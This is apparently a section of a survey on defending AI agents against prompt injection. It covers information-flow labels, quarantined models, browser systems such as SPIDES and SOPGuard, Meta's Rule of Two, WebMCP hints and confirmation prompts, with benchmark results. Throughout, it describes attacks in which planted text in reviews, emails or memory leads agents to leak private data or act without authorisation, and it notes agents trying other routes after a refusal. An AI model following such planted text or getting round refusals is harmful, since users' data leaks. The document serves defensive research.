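Costa and colleagues at Microsoft have the software check two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that action. It may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

The software can't determine which parts of the context a model used, so by default it gives each output the combined labels of everything in the context. This causes label creep, where once an agent has read a stranger's comment and a private email, everything it writes counts as both untrusted and private, even a harmless search.

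In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents that pass data to each other. The creep was less severe when agents could communicate directly and when only a few of them held the sensitive tools, but no arrangement prevented it. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that estimates which inputs affected each output and drops the labels of the rest. On an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes, and each miss could let data leak.

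### A planner that never reads untrusted text

Developers can also limit label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the context. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses every action, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so a hostile passage can make it give a wrong answer but can't make it act. The software stores untrusted material in variables, which the planning model can pass between tools by name without seeing their contents.

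Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants three emails summarised and the summary sent to a coworker on Slack. The planner calls the mail tool, and the software stores the emails in a variable. The planner then has the quarantined model summarise the emails in that variable, and the software stores the summary in a second variable, which the planner sends to the coworker. A hostile email could distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient, whose name came from the user.

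CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, combine this division with labels. They differ in how they handle tasks such as "do what's on my to-do list", where the next step depends on text that the planner can't see. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the planner reveal a variable, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the software restricts its later actions. FIDES can also have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of untrusted influence, so a developer might accept it where free text would be too dangerous.

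With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking, travel and Slack. Using OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same kind of enforcement. FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent sends directly. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer private information. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would block almost any outward action once the agent had read private data.

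Kolluri and colleagues report that systems of this kind complete up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than undefended agents. They consider this comparison unfair because a careful company would make an undefended agent ask for approval before each consequential action. They therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals.

They also let the user approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, if the user approves a hostile email, the system will trust its instructions.

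### Why web pages are harder to label

FIDES relies on tools with clearly defined data and effects. A mail tool returns a message with its sender and recipients, which the software can use to work out the labels. A tool for sending messages only sends messages. A browser provides much less information about its data and effects.

A shop's page may contain the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card, all from the same origin. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) mentions labelling text by origin as an option for web agents, but on this page all three items would get the same label. As Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPIDES*, trusting the whole page could let a review trigger a purchase, while distrusting it would mean asking the user about every consequential action.

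The effect of a click is also hard to predict. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, point out that the same click command might buy a product, reply to a review or open an advertisement, depending on the element the agent clicks. To find out which, the software has to examine a page that may contain the attacker's text. The ceLLMate system instead checks the web requests that result from a click.

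### The origin list

Trail of Bits proposes a simple rule that needs no help from websites. The browser keeps a list of the origins of all pages and attachments loaded in a chat, and counts each file as a different origin. The list determines which requests the agent may make:

- If the list is empty, the agent may make any request.
- If it contains one origin, the agent may make requests only to that origin.
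- If it contains several, the agent may make no requests, because the browser can't tell which origin influenced the model.

Once Ines's agent had read the thread, the list would contain the forum's origin. The browser would then refuse the request to her webmail, so the agent would never reach the appointment. The same rule would stop Berschadski's invoice agent from opening a second billing site.

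Web search is hard to handle because the results come from many sites and the query itself can leak data. Trail of Bits would allow searches only in a chat whose list of origins is empty. Read literally, this rule would prevent the agent from opening any of the results, because the search would already have added several origins to the list.

### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues, who created SOPBench, also designed SOPGuard, which asks the user about a transfer between origins instead of forbidding it. It works in four steps:

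1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin as its label.
2. When the agent derives something new from stored text, such as an average of several transactions, SOPGuard gives the result the labels of the items it came from.
3. When the agent is about to write on a page, SOPGuard compares the labels of the text with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and names the origins in a pop-up. The agent continues only if the user approves.

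BrowserOS's violation rate on SOPBench fell to 0.00 for both planted text and framed pages when Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no statistically significant change in completion rates.

The result of zero violations shows that SOPGuard intervened when it should have. Users could still lose data by approving a transfer they should have refused, because approved transfers don't count as violations. SOPBench also counts only exact copies, which are probably easier to trace than summaries.

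To trace a summary, the agent's own model has to identify the stored items it used. Attaching every origin the agent has visited would avoid this step, but SOPGuard would then ask even about a reply based entirely on the current page. Wang and colleagues tested the model's judgement by comparing its labels with labels chosen by people. They divided the number of origins in both sets by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 on average with data from up to ten origins.

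SOPGuard can miss a leak if the model mistakes where data came from, such as by attributing a bank balance to the page it is writing on. The origins then match, so SOPGuard doesn't request approval. Wang and colleagues tried to cause such mistakes with planted text. Handwritten attacks had almost no effect, and automatically optimised ones raised the violation rate only slightly, but the researchers accept that stronger attacks may be possible. SOPGuard's protection therefore depends partly on the model not being misled by hostile text.

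The check applies to tools that write on a page, such as those that fill in a field. To stop a leak like Ines's, the software would also have to check the addresses the agent opens.

### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence, UCM, for pages that mix trusted and untrusted text. UCM replaces reviews, comments and advertisements with placeholders before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs to know something about a hidden passage, it asks a quarantined model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An instruction to open another site can't pass through these answers.

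Agents with UCM completed about as many tasks on ten purpose-built sites as agents without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the median cost. Some tasks on GitLab, a site for software projects, required free text, such as the name of a requested feature. UCM could return this text if the user approved it first.

An attacker can still supply a false answer. If the agent has to find the critical bug in a list and act on it, a hostile bug report could make the quarantined model select that report, and the agent would act on it. UCM also has no reader labels, so it doesn't track whether the agent sends private data to the wrong site.

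### SPIDES

SPIDES, released in October 2026, combines masking with both kinds of label. Its developers include members of the FIDES and UCM teams.

The user keeps a list of origins whose operators they trust. SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on these sites. Their operators label each page element as trusted or untrusted, and list the origins that may receive any private data the element contains. An element without its own label takes the label of the nearest enclosing element that has one. If no enclosing element has one, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. It treats everything on a site that is not on the user's list as untrusted and public.

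The agent's context also has a label, which starts as trusted and public. SPIDES hides part of a page behind a variable if showing it would make the context untrusted or reduce the set of permitted readers. The agent can pass the variable to a quarantined model, which puts its answer in another variable and leaves the context label unchanged. If the planner needs to see the content, it can reveal the variable, but the context then permanently takes on that variable's restrictions.

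SPIDES controls the agent's actions with two policies. *Trusted Action* holds if neither the context nor the data in the action is untrusted. *Permitted Flow* holds if the receiving origin, o, may read both the context and the data in the action:

o ∈ R(context) ∩ R(data)

Here R stands for the set of permitted readers. The action determines which policy SPIDES applies.

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
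| Reading the current page | None |
| Filling in a field without submitting it, on any site | Either policy |
| Clicking, submitting or opening a page on a trusted site | Trusted Action |
| Clicking, submitting or opening a page on any other site | Either policy |
| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

If an action doesn't meet its requirement, SPIDES asks the user, unless the action is running code, which it blocks without asking. The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted sites because the user may be signed in there, and a click could place an order or delete an account.

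### A saved card and a review

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop.com page that sells earphones. The product's name and price are trusted and public. The latest review is untrusted and public, and contains a planted instruction. A saved card's details are trusted, but only the user and shop.com may read them. At first the agent sees the price and two variables, one for the review and one for the card.

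If the agent reveals the card, the context is still trusted, but its readers are now only the user and shop.com. The agent can place an order because no untrusted text has influenced it. It can even enter the card details on another site, since SPIDES requires only one of Permitted Flow and Trusted Action, and Trusted Action still holds when Permitted Flow fails for that transfer.

When the agent then reveals the review as well, the context becomes untrusted, and its readers remain the user and shop.com. Trusted Action now fails for everything the agent does, so SPIDES requires the user's approval before the agent places an order. The agent may still fill in a field on shop.com, which is a permitted reader, but it needs approval to submit the field or to send anything to another site.

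The last column of the table shows what would happen if the agent revealed only the review.

| Next action | Card revealed | Card, then review revealed | Only review revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a field on shop.com without submitting | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Place an order on shop.com | Allowed | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| Enter the card details on another site | Allowed | Ask the user | Ask the user |
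| Open an ordinary page on a site outside the trusted list | Allowed | Ask the user | Allowed |

In the last row, the agent can open an outside page when its context contains only the review, because nothing in the review is private. Once the context also contains the card details, even a request with an ordinary address needs approval, since the agent's choice of page might reveal something about the card. SPIDES could interrupt an attack like the Memory Heist this way, provided the software had labelled the user's details as private.

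### Why one policy is enough to send data

A user may ask an agent to send a delivery address from a shop to a friend on Discord. The shop probably hasn't listed Discord as a permitted reader, so Permitted Flow would fail. But if the agent has read nothing untrusted, no outsider could have requested the transfer, and SPIDES treats it as one the user wants. Costa and colleagues call this robust declassification.

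An agent that has read a review may also need to send, for example, a product name to a price-comparison site. This transfer fails Trusted Action, but it is harmless if the site is allowed to read everything in the context and the data. If SPIDES required transfers to satisfy both policies, it would ask for approval of both transfers. Because it accepts either policy, it allows both, but still requires approval when untrusted text may have influenced a transfer and the recipient isn't a permitted reader.

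This makes SPIDES much better at stopping attacks than at stopping the agent's own mistakes. In a trusted context, SPIDES lets the agent send private data to any site, even if the user didn't intend it. A trusted shop could ask for unnecessary personal details in a form, as in GapLeak, and the agent could supply them from another account without approval. The same form on a site outside the list would count as untrusted. If the agent had to reveal the form's questions to answer them, SPIDES would require the user's approval before the agent entered private details that the site had no permission to read.

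### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, an imitation web of 28 linked sites that includes a shop, a social network and a search engine. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require data to move between sites, and 56 attacks. In half the attacks, the attacker tries to get private data sent to an unauthorised recipient. In the other half, the attacker tries to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The attacker places hostile material on their own site, in posts on trusted sites, or in third-party frames. The researchers ran every task and attack five times on each of five models.

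In 50 of the 56 attacks, whenever a planted instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wanted. This measured how well the controls hold after the model has failed, without relying on the model to fall for the attack. The other six attacks used false information instead of instructions, and the software left the models' responses unchanged.

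| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks completed | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks completed | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tasks completed | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, tasks completed | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, tasks completed | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| Attack success, all models | 58–96% | 53.2–73.2% | 4.6–6.8% | 0% |

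UCM blocked every planted instruction, so all the successful attacks against it used false information. Zverev and colleagues also tested UCM+, their extension of UCM. Its quarantined model can write free text but returns it in a variable that the planner can't read. UCM+ blocked every attack without asking the user anything. However, it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model, partly because its planner can't read a hidden value even when the next step depends on it.

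SPIDES completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent on three models, but clearly more with Claude Opus 5.5. The better result with Opus was partly because Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding that material from the main model. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

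SPIDES and SOPGuard prompt the user about different things, as two cases show. In an ordinary task, the agent had to copy a product name from a deals site into a shopping search engine to check a discount. SOPGuard prompted the user in all 25 runs, and SPIDES in only four. In one attack, a message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard didn't prompt the user because the data never left the site, so the attack succeeded in all 25 runs, whereas SPIDES stopped it in every run.

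SPIDES would have let the agent type the address into the profile, because the social network was a permitted reader. It stopped the attack at the click on "Save changes", an action that requires a trusted context. A site that saves text as the agent types would have published the address before that click. Reader labels are lists of origins, so SPIDES can't distinguish a private field from a public one on the same site.

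### Approvals in MicroNet

SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard requires fewer partly because it doesn't check for most of the risks that SPIDES does. Zverev and colleagues therefore also compared the systems after adding approvals to the other systems until all gave the same protection as SPIDES. With at most eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model.

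These results assume an ideal user who approves every request in the ordinary tasks and, in the attacks, refuses every request that the attacker has influenced. The completion rates therefore include work that SPIDES would not have let the agent do alone, and the 0% attack rate is for SPIDES combined with a person who never approves the wrong action. A real user might approve a harmful request after approving two harmless ones.

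The same researchers wrote SPIDES and the sites, tasks, attacks and labels used to test it, so the labels were as accurate as they could make them. The attacks also favour SPIDES over SOPGuard, because half of them aim at unauthorised actions, which SOPGuard was not designed to stop. This doesn't make the results wrong, but they don't show how SPIDES would perform on sites whose operators labelled their pages hastily or not at all. The researchers have published the code and the test sites, so others can check the results.

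### Who would label the web

SPIDES depends heavily on these operators, as Ines's case shows. Suppose her webmail provider has labelled each message as untrusted and readable only by her and the webmail site, and the forum is not on her trusted list. If the agent has the quarantined model summarise the thread, the stranger's comment never reaches the planner. If the planner reveals the comment instead, SPIDES prompts Ines before the agent opens her mail.

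If the provider has added no labels, Ines is less protected and gets no sign that anything is wrong. If the webmail site is on her list, SPIDES still prompts her before the agent goes there from the forum. But it treats the messages themselves as trusted and public, so a hostile email could direct the agent without any warning. If the site is not on her list, SPIDES treats her messages as public and would let the agent send her appointment to the stranger's server.

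Labelling a site may not take long. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand with only 15 to 30 rules each, because one rule can cover every comment or review. However, UCM's rules only mark untrusted text. SPIDES also requires specifying who may read each piece of private data, which takes a better understanding of the site. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide.

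A language model could write the labels where operators don't. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of a page with its text removed, so that nothing an attacker had written could influence it. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. An attacker could look for an element the model missed and post there. On GitLab, the model also hid many harmless elements, which makes an agent less useful but not less safe.

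Villa and colleagues' system, Prismata, also works without labels from the site. A model decides whether the user's task requires each button or link based only on that element and the elements that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% of the untrusted passages were placed where they could influence a decision. Prismata reduced that share to about 0.1% by checking for clues such as a "Reviews" heading before reading further into the page.

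In tests, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. It limits the agent to actions the task requires but doesn't track who may read the data. An attacker could still misuse an action the task allows, such as sending a message.

Labels are easier to supply for tools than for pages, because there are fewer tools and their developers know what each one does. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) labels each tool by whether it reads or writes confidential data. All calls go through a gateway that keeps a label for the session. In the GitHub attack that Willison cites, reading a public bug report would mark the session as public, and the gateway would then refuse to open a private repository. But GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private repositories, so one label can't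 describe it. The developer would have to split it into two tools or make it report which kind of repository it had opened.

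## Permissions, confirmations and the design of agent tools

A developer can avoid some of this labelling by deciding, before the agent starts, which tools it may use together. The user's login doesn't determine this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

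### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The list is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also includes changing state, so the rule covers attacks in which planted text tricks an agent into deleting files or placing an order.

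Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam email could instruct it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. In the AB configuration, the bot can still read and search the whole inbox, but it can send a new message only to a trusted recipient or after a person has checked the draft. The spam may still mislead the model, but the bot can't send the private messages to the attacker unless a person approves the draft. The drawback is that the user has to review every draft to someone outside the trusted group.

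An agent that can message only trusted recipients can still leak data, however. In PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork, the agent sent a message only to its own user, and the images in that message leaked the files. Developers who remove property C therefore have to consider what happens when someone opens a message, as well as who receives it.

The limit also applies per session, and a new session begins with an empty context window. But long-term memory can carry a private fact or a planted instruction into the next session, as in the CoSnitch attack, so an agent can have a property that none of its current tools gives it.

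Evoke Security (2025) objects that the AB configuration makes users responsible for security, a job they are unlikely to do reliably. Meta partly concedes this, citing a user who blindly confirms a warning as an example of how a compliant design can fail.

Meta's diagram of the rule, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe". But the text says only that the rule prevents the most serious results of prompt injection, and excludes false answers and the agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that reads no hostile text can still put a medical detail in the wrong form.

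Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It might start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The change has to be permanent because the context still contains whatever the agent read on the web. If external communication were restored, that text could make the agent send out data it had since read from the internal systems.

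### Which sites Chrome's agent may read and write

The Rule of Two is hard to apply to a browser agent, which often has to read strangers' text, use the user's accounts and act on websites in the same task. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets instead restrict which sites the agent can use. Parker explains that each session has a list of read-only origins, whose content the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. The agent can carry data only to read-writable origins. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site read-writable.

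The planning model proposes new origins, and a separate gating function, which doesn't read web content, decides whether each one is relevant to the task. The browser withholds the content of any frame whose origin is on neither list. The model can also read pages that the user explicitly shares. In Ines's case, the forum comment might make the planner propose her webmail, but the gating function should classify it as irrelevant to summarising a forum thread.

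Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable list. This may be why Chrome's agent read a frame from another site when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026, though their test couldn't establish the cause.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how Chrome decides whether a site is relevant to a task and how well that decision would withstand malicious input. Shielding the gating function from web pages helps only partly, because the function still evaluates proposals from a planner that has read those pages. A hostile page could lead the planner to propose a site whose name suits the task.

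Even a correct decision doesn't stop a leak within a permitted site, such as one through a GitHub comment that the attacker can read. A similar problem came up in a November discussion of agentic browsing recorded by W3C (2025), the consortium that develops web standards. One participant supported a fixed "outer envelope" of sites on which an agent may act, because attempts to make models resist injections could go on forever. Another asked what would stop a shop from steering the agent to a slightly overpriced product. A list of permitted sites would not prevent this, because the purchase takes place on one of them.

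### Policies that websites supply

A list of origins also doesn't distinguish reading an email from deleting it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that distinguishes them by checking web requests instead of clicks. A request, unlike a click, usually has one fixed meaning. On GitLab, for instance, submitting data to one particular address always adds a new access key to the account.

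The system works in three stages:

1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its requests and what each one does. The site, a company's administrators or a trusted outside group also supplies policies based on that list, such as permission to comment on issues or to place orders below a set price.
2. When the user states a task, a language model selects the policies that fit it and fills in details such as the price.
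3. A browser extension checks each request the agent causes and blocks any that the policies don't allow.

Meng and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, forbidding an agent to open Hacker News directly. The agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A rule about one tool leaves other routes open, but both of these routes end in a request to the same site.

The extension blocked the prompt injections in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and made tasks 7.25% to 15% slower. Models selected and completed the policies with over 94% accuracy. That is good for a convenience feature, but several tasks in every hundred could still run under the wrong policy. The user will notice if the policy is too strict, because the task will stop, but will see no sign of the error if it is too permissive.

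ceLLMate doesn't track data. If a policy allows the agent to comment on an issue, the agent can put a private email in the comment. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also object that the system depends on correct policies and leaves much of the work to web developers. Meng and colleagues reply that sites already maintain similar files, including content security policies and instructions for search engines. Even so, a user gets this protection only on sites for which someone has done the work.

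### Sessions without the user's cookies

Trail of Bits proposes running the agent in a separate session without the user's cookies, which requires nothing from websites. Meta applies this method to a hypothetical research assistant that has to open arbitrary addresses and fill in forms. The assistant keeps properties A and C but loses B, because its browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins.

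The separate session doesn't protect anything the user writes in the request. If someone asks for clinics that treat a particular illness, every page the assistant opens could receive the name of the illness. Meta accepts this and advises developers to tell users how the assistant might share their data.

Isolation also has to be restored after a task that needs an account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the agent in ChatGPT Atlas saw personalised pages only after they had switched it to a "logged in" state, and that this setting persisted. A user who switches it on to pay one bill may leave it on for a month of other browsing. A developer could avoid this by ending the access when the task ends, but the user would then be asked again next time. Anthropic is stricter with the most sensitive sites, such as banks, which its Chrome extension blocks completely.

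### What WebMCP enforces and what it only signals

WebMCP gives websites another way to influence what agents do, because each site describes its own tools. Google (2026) published security guidance for these sites in June and updated it on 1 September. It covers settings that the browser enforces and hints that an agent may ignore.

| Setting | What it expresses | What puts it into effect | How a hostile site could misuse it |
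|---|---|---|---|
| exposedTo | Which other origins may find and call the tool | The browser | By offering its own harmful tools to other sites |
| "tools" permissions policy | Whether a frame from another site may offer tools | The browser | Only if the surrounding page allows the frame to offer tools |
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | The agent, if it chooses | By making a false claim, to avoid a confirmation |
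| untrustedContentHint | The output may contain outsiders' text | The agent, if it chooses | By leaving it off |
| consequentialHint | The action is significant or hard to undo | The agent or browser, if it chooses | By leaving it off |
| requestUserInteraction | The tool needs the user's input before it continues | The site's own code | By never asking, or by asking constantly |

By default, other websites can't see or call a site's tools. A developer can use `exposedTo` to name secure origins that may do so. Chrome for Developers explains that a frame from another site can't offer tools unless the surrounding page permits it. These are firm limits on other sites, but they don't restrict the browser's own agent, which can call a tool on one site and type the result on another.

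The hints are useful mainly when the site is honest. In separate guidance for agent builders, Google (2026) advises assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or readOnlyHint clearly indicates otherwise. If an agent follows this advice literally, a hostile site can avoid a confirmation by falsely describing a tool as read-only. The documentation for agent-browser, a tool for operating browsers, sets a safer rule that a page's hints can't bypass the agent's own confirmation policy, because the hints may be false. A builder can still let a hint add a confirmation, since a false warning only makes the user answer an unnecessary question.

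Google's June version did not include consequentialHint. The group developing WebMCP had debated such a hint in May and found it hard to define, according to the minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, but participants had trouble classifying a calendar invitation that goes to other people. The designers of the older Model Context Protocol face similar pressure for finer categories. Model Context Protocol (2026) counts five proposals for new hints in about a year.

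With a request for user interaction, by contrast, the page itself shows the user a prompt and waits for the answer. An honest shop can use this to protect its checkout from an agent misled by someone else's text. It doesn't protect users from a dishonest shop, and participants at the May meeting worried that an abusive page could keep prompting the user.

In June, the group considered replacing the function with one called requestUserInput. It agreed to first specify a mode much like the existing function, according to W3C's minutes of 11 June. A second mode, still under discussion, would direct the user to a separate address. The user could then type a password straight into a site without it entering the agent's context, so the agent could not leak the password.

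### Why a read-only tool can leak

The readOnlyHint describes whether a tool changes anything on the site, but not what information the tool reveals or to whom. Google gives the example of getFavoriteProducts, a tool that changes nothing but returns information about the user to its caller. Google advises sites to expose such a tool only to other sites they would share the data with directly.

Data can also leak through what the agent sends to a tool. Planted text could make the agent put the contents of an email in a search query, and the site would then receive the email even though the search changes nothing. A site can also collect personal data without planted text by giving the tool more parameters than it needs. Google recommends having a second model, which hasn't read the page, check that a tool call includes personal data only when the tool strictly requires it. This check would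 catch an unnecessary pregnancy parameter in a clothes search more easily than a private phrase in an ordinary search query.

Finally, the output of a read-only tool may contain an injection that affects the agent's next call. Requiring confirmation only for calls that change state would therefore still let an attacker inject instructions and extract data through read-only tools.

### The unfinished security review of WebMCP

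The WebMCP specification began with no text under its security heading. On a W3C mailing list, Di Maio urged developers not to use WebMCP on live sites until someone had defined a security model. By June 2026 the group had written and approved security and privacy considerations, and it submitted them to other W3C groups for review. The part on agents that carry data between origins was still a placeholder.

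W3C's minutes of 20 August show that none of the three main reviews had produced an official response. The Technical Architecture Group, which examines the design of new web features, was responsible for one, and the other two covered privacy and security. A separate threat model existed only as a draft. Dominic Farolino told the meeting that security was one of the biggest obstacles, partly because people confused WebMCP with broader problems such as agents mixing data from different tabs. The distinction is fair, since agents carried data between sites before WebMCP existed. But it doesn't protect users whose data leaks through a WebMCP tool, and for now they depend on whoever builds the agent for that protection.

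According to W3C's minutes of 25 June, the group was also preparing to move WebMCP to a working group, which could take it into W3C's formal standards process.

### What a confirmation has to show

Most of these designs rely on the user to decide when a fixed rule can't. To judge a transfer, the user needs to know what data will move, where it came from, who will be able to read it and whether their request called for it. A prompt for permission to "open a page" gives Ines none of this information. She could make a sensible decision if the prompt showed that the agent was about to send "hospital appointment, 14 March" from her webmail to an unfamiliar server, and that her request for a summary involved neither the appointment nor the server.

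A confirmation prompt that names only the receiving site often gives the user too little information to judge who will get the data. An address at docs.google.com could belong to a colleague's document or an attacker's form, and a reply to a support ticket goes to everyone who can read the ticket. The prompt should also take the details it shows from the pending request rather than from the model's description of it, because planted text can influence that description. If the software can't decode the data into readable text, refusing the request is safer than showing the user unreadable text to approve.

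*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with files on a user's computer. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, for instance because the user had switched off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. It typically showed a command, such as one to run a setup script, without explaining what the command would do to the user's files. A web agent that asks only for permission to click "Submit" likewise fails to explain what the click will do.

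*Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, reports that people also consider whether they could undo an action. It suggests showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone and reserving stronger warnings for those that are hard to reverse. By that standard, sending private data to an outside party deserves the strongest warning, because the disclosure can't be undone.

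The same study notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. If Ines refuses to let the agent open a web address, the agent might put the same data in a form. The software should therefore apply a refusal to the data and its recipient, whatever tool the agent tries next.

### Warning fatigue and predicted permissions

Each extra prompt makes the others less effective. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research from 2007 to 2010 which found that people don't reliably notice or act on browser and operating-system warnings, and that frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour. The newer evidence comes largely from people who write software. Neither set of evidence shows how often an ordinary user would approve a harmful transfer by a web agent, but both suggest that it is too optimistic to model users as perfectly attentive, as the SPIDES tests do.

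Chrome tries to ask the user for confirmation only at important moments. It asks before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before the agent signs in with a saved password. The agent is also meant to pause before purchases, messages and similar actions. The site check works even when the model is misled, but this pause depends on the agent recognising the action correctly.

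Predicting users' answers can also reduce the number of permission prompts. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that an assistant trained to do this could substantially cut the number of decisions left to the user. The assistant can draw on past choices, the current task and the preferences people reveal in their instructions. It also has to resist manipulation, since agents deal with untrustworthy parties who would benefit from wrong predictions.

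*Let the Agent Do It?* raises the more basic problem that repeated approvals in the training data may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than trust in the agent. Suppose a tired user approves 100 requests, including five they would have refused had they read them properly. A model that predicts the user's clicks perfectly will approve those five too, and it will keep approving similar requests when the user is rested.

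Instead of approving each action, people can write permission rules before they start a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is designed to compare this method with approval of each action and with automated review. It measures both the harmful actions blocked and the time people spend writing rules and answering prompts, which is fairer than only counting prompts. It also cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after an ambiguous request.

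A written rule protects the user only if something enforces it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) distinguishes how a system derives a rule from how it enforces it. Enforcement ranges from ordinary code that checks every action to passing the rule to the agent and relying on it to comply. The five commercial agents examined in the paper, including Claude, Codex and ChatGPT's agent mode, rarely emphasised enforcement by ordinary code. A user who writes "never share my medical details" may reasonably expect the system to block such sharing, but the rule may only be added to the agent's context as another instruction.

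Prediction is least risky for deciding what an agent may read, because a later check can still stop the data from leaving. It is a poor basis for approving the transfer.

### Priorities for an assistant with three tools

An assistant that can search the user's mail, fetch web pages and fill in forms has access to private data, reads text written by strangers, and has two ways to send data out. The measures below start with those that still work when the model obeys an attacker and the user isn't paying attention.

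1. Enable only the tools that the user's request needs, before the agent reads anything, and fetch pages without cookies or long-term memory. A request to summarise a forum thread then puts no mail at risk. The cost is that pages behind a login won't open, and a task that unexpectedly requires mail has to stop and ask.
2. Disable page fetching once a mail search has returned anything, and keep it off until a new session begins. Fetching comes before forms because it can leak data without a click or any visible sign, and a few visits to fixed addresses can reveal a login code. The agent has to finish its web research first and can't look up something it finds in an email. Stored copies of pages, as in Lockdown Mode, would restore part of this ability.
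3. Make the mail tool return less. It can limit results to the senders and dates the task requires, return the relevant passage instead of the whole message, and leave out login codes and password resets. If everything else fails, the attacker gets less, and the agent has fewer irrelevant details to disclose by mistake. Some searches will miss the right message.
4. Restrict the form tool to the site the user named, and have it enter nothing until the user has approved the values. Some pages send text as the agent types, so a prompt at the "Submit" button can come too late. The tool could skip the prompt when every value came from the user's own request, which would keep prompts rarer. Other forms will cost an interruption, and those whose questions depend on earlier answers may need several.
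5. Scan emails and pages for planted instructions. This comes last because an attacker can reword the text until it passes, but it is the only one of these measures that might also prevent a false answer. It adds delay, and it will sometimes remove harmless text that the agent needed.

Suppose Ines gives this assistant her airline's web address and asks it to find her booking reference in her mail and check her in. The mail search returns the relevant lines of the airline's message, and page fetching shuts off. The form tool opens the airline's site, and Ines approves sending the reference and her surname. A hostile email among the search results could still lead the assistant to propose different values, but Ines would see them before they were sent, and they could go only to the airline.

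If Ines writes only "my airline", the assistant would have to find the address itself, and a forged booking confirmation could supply a false one. The assistant could prevent this by asking her for the address before searching her mail, though she would have to answer one more question.
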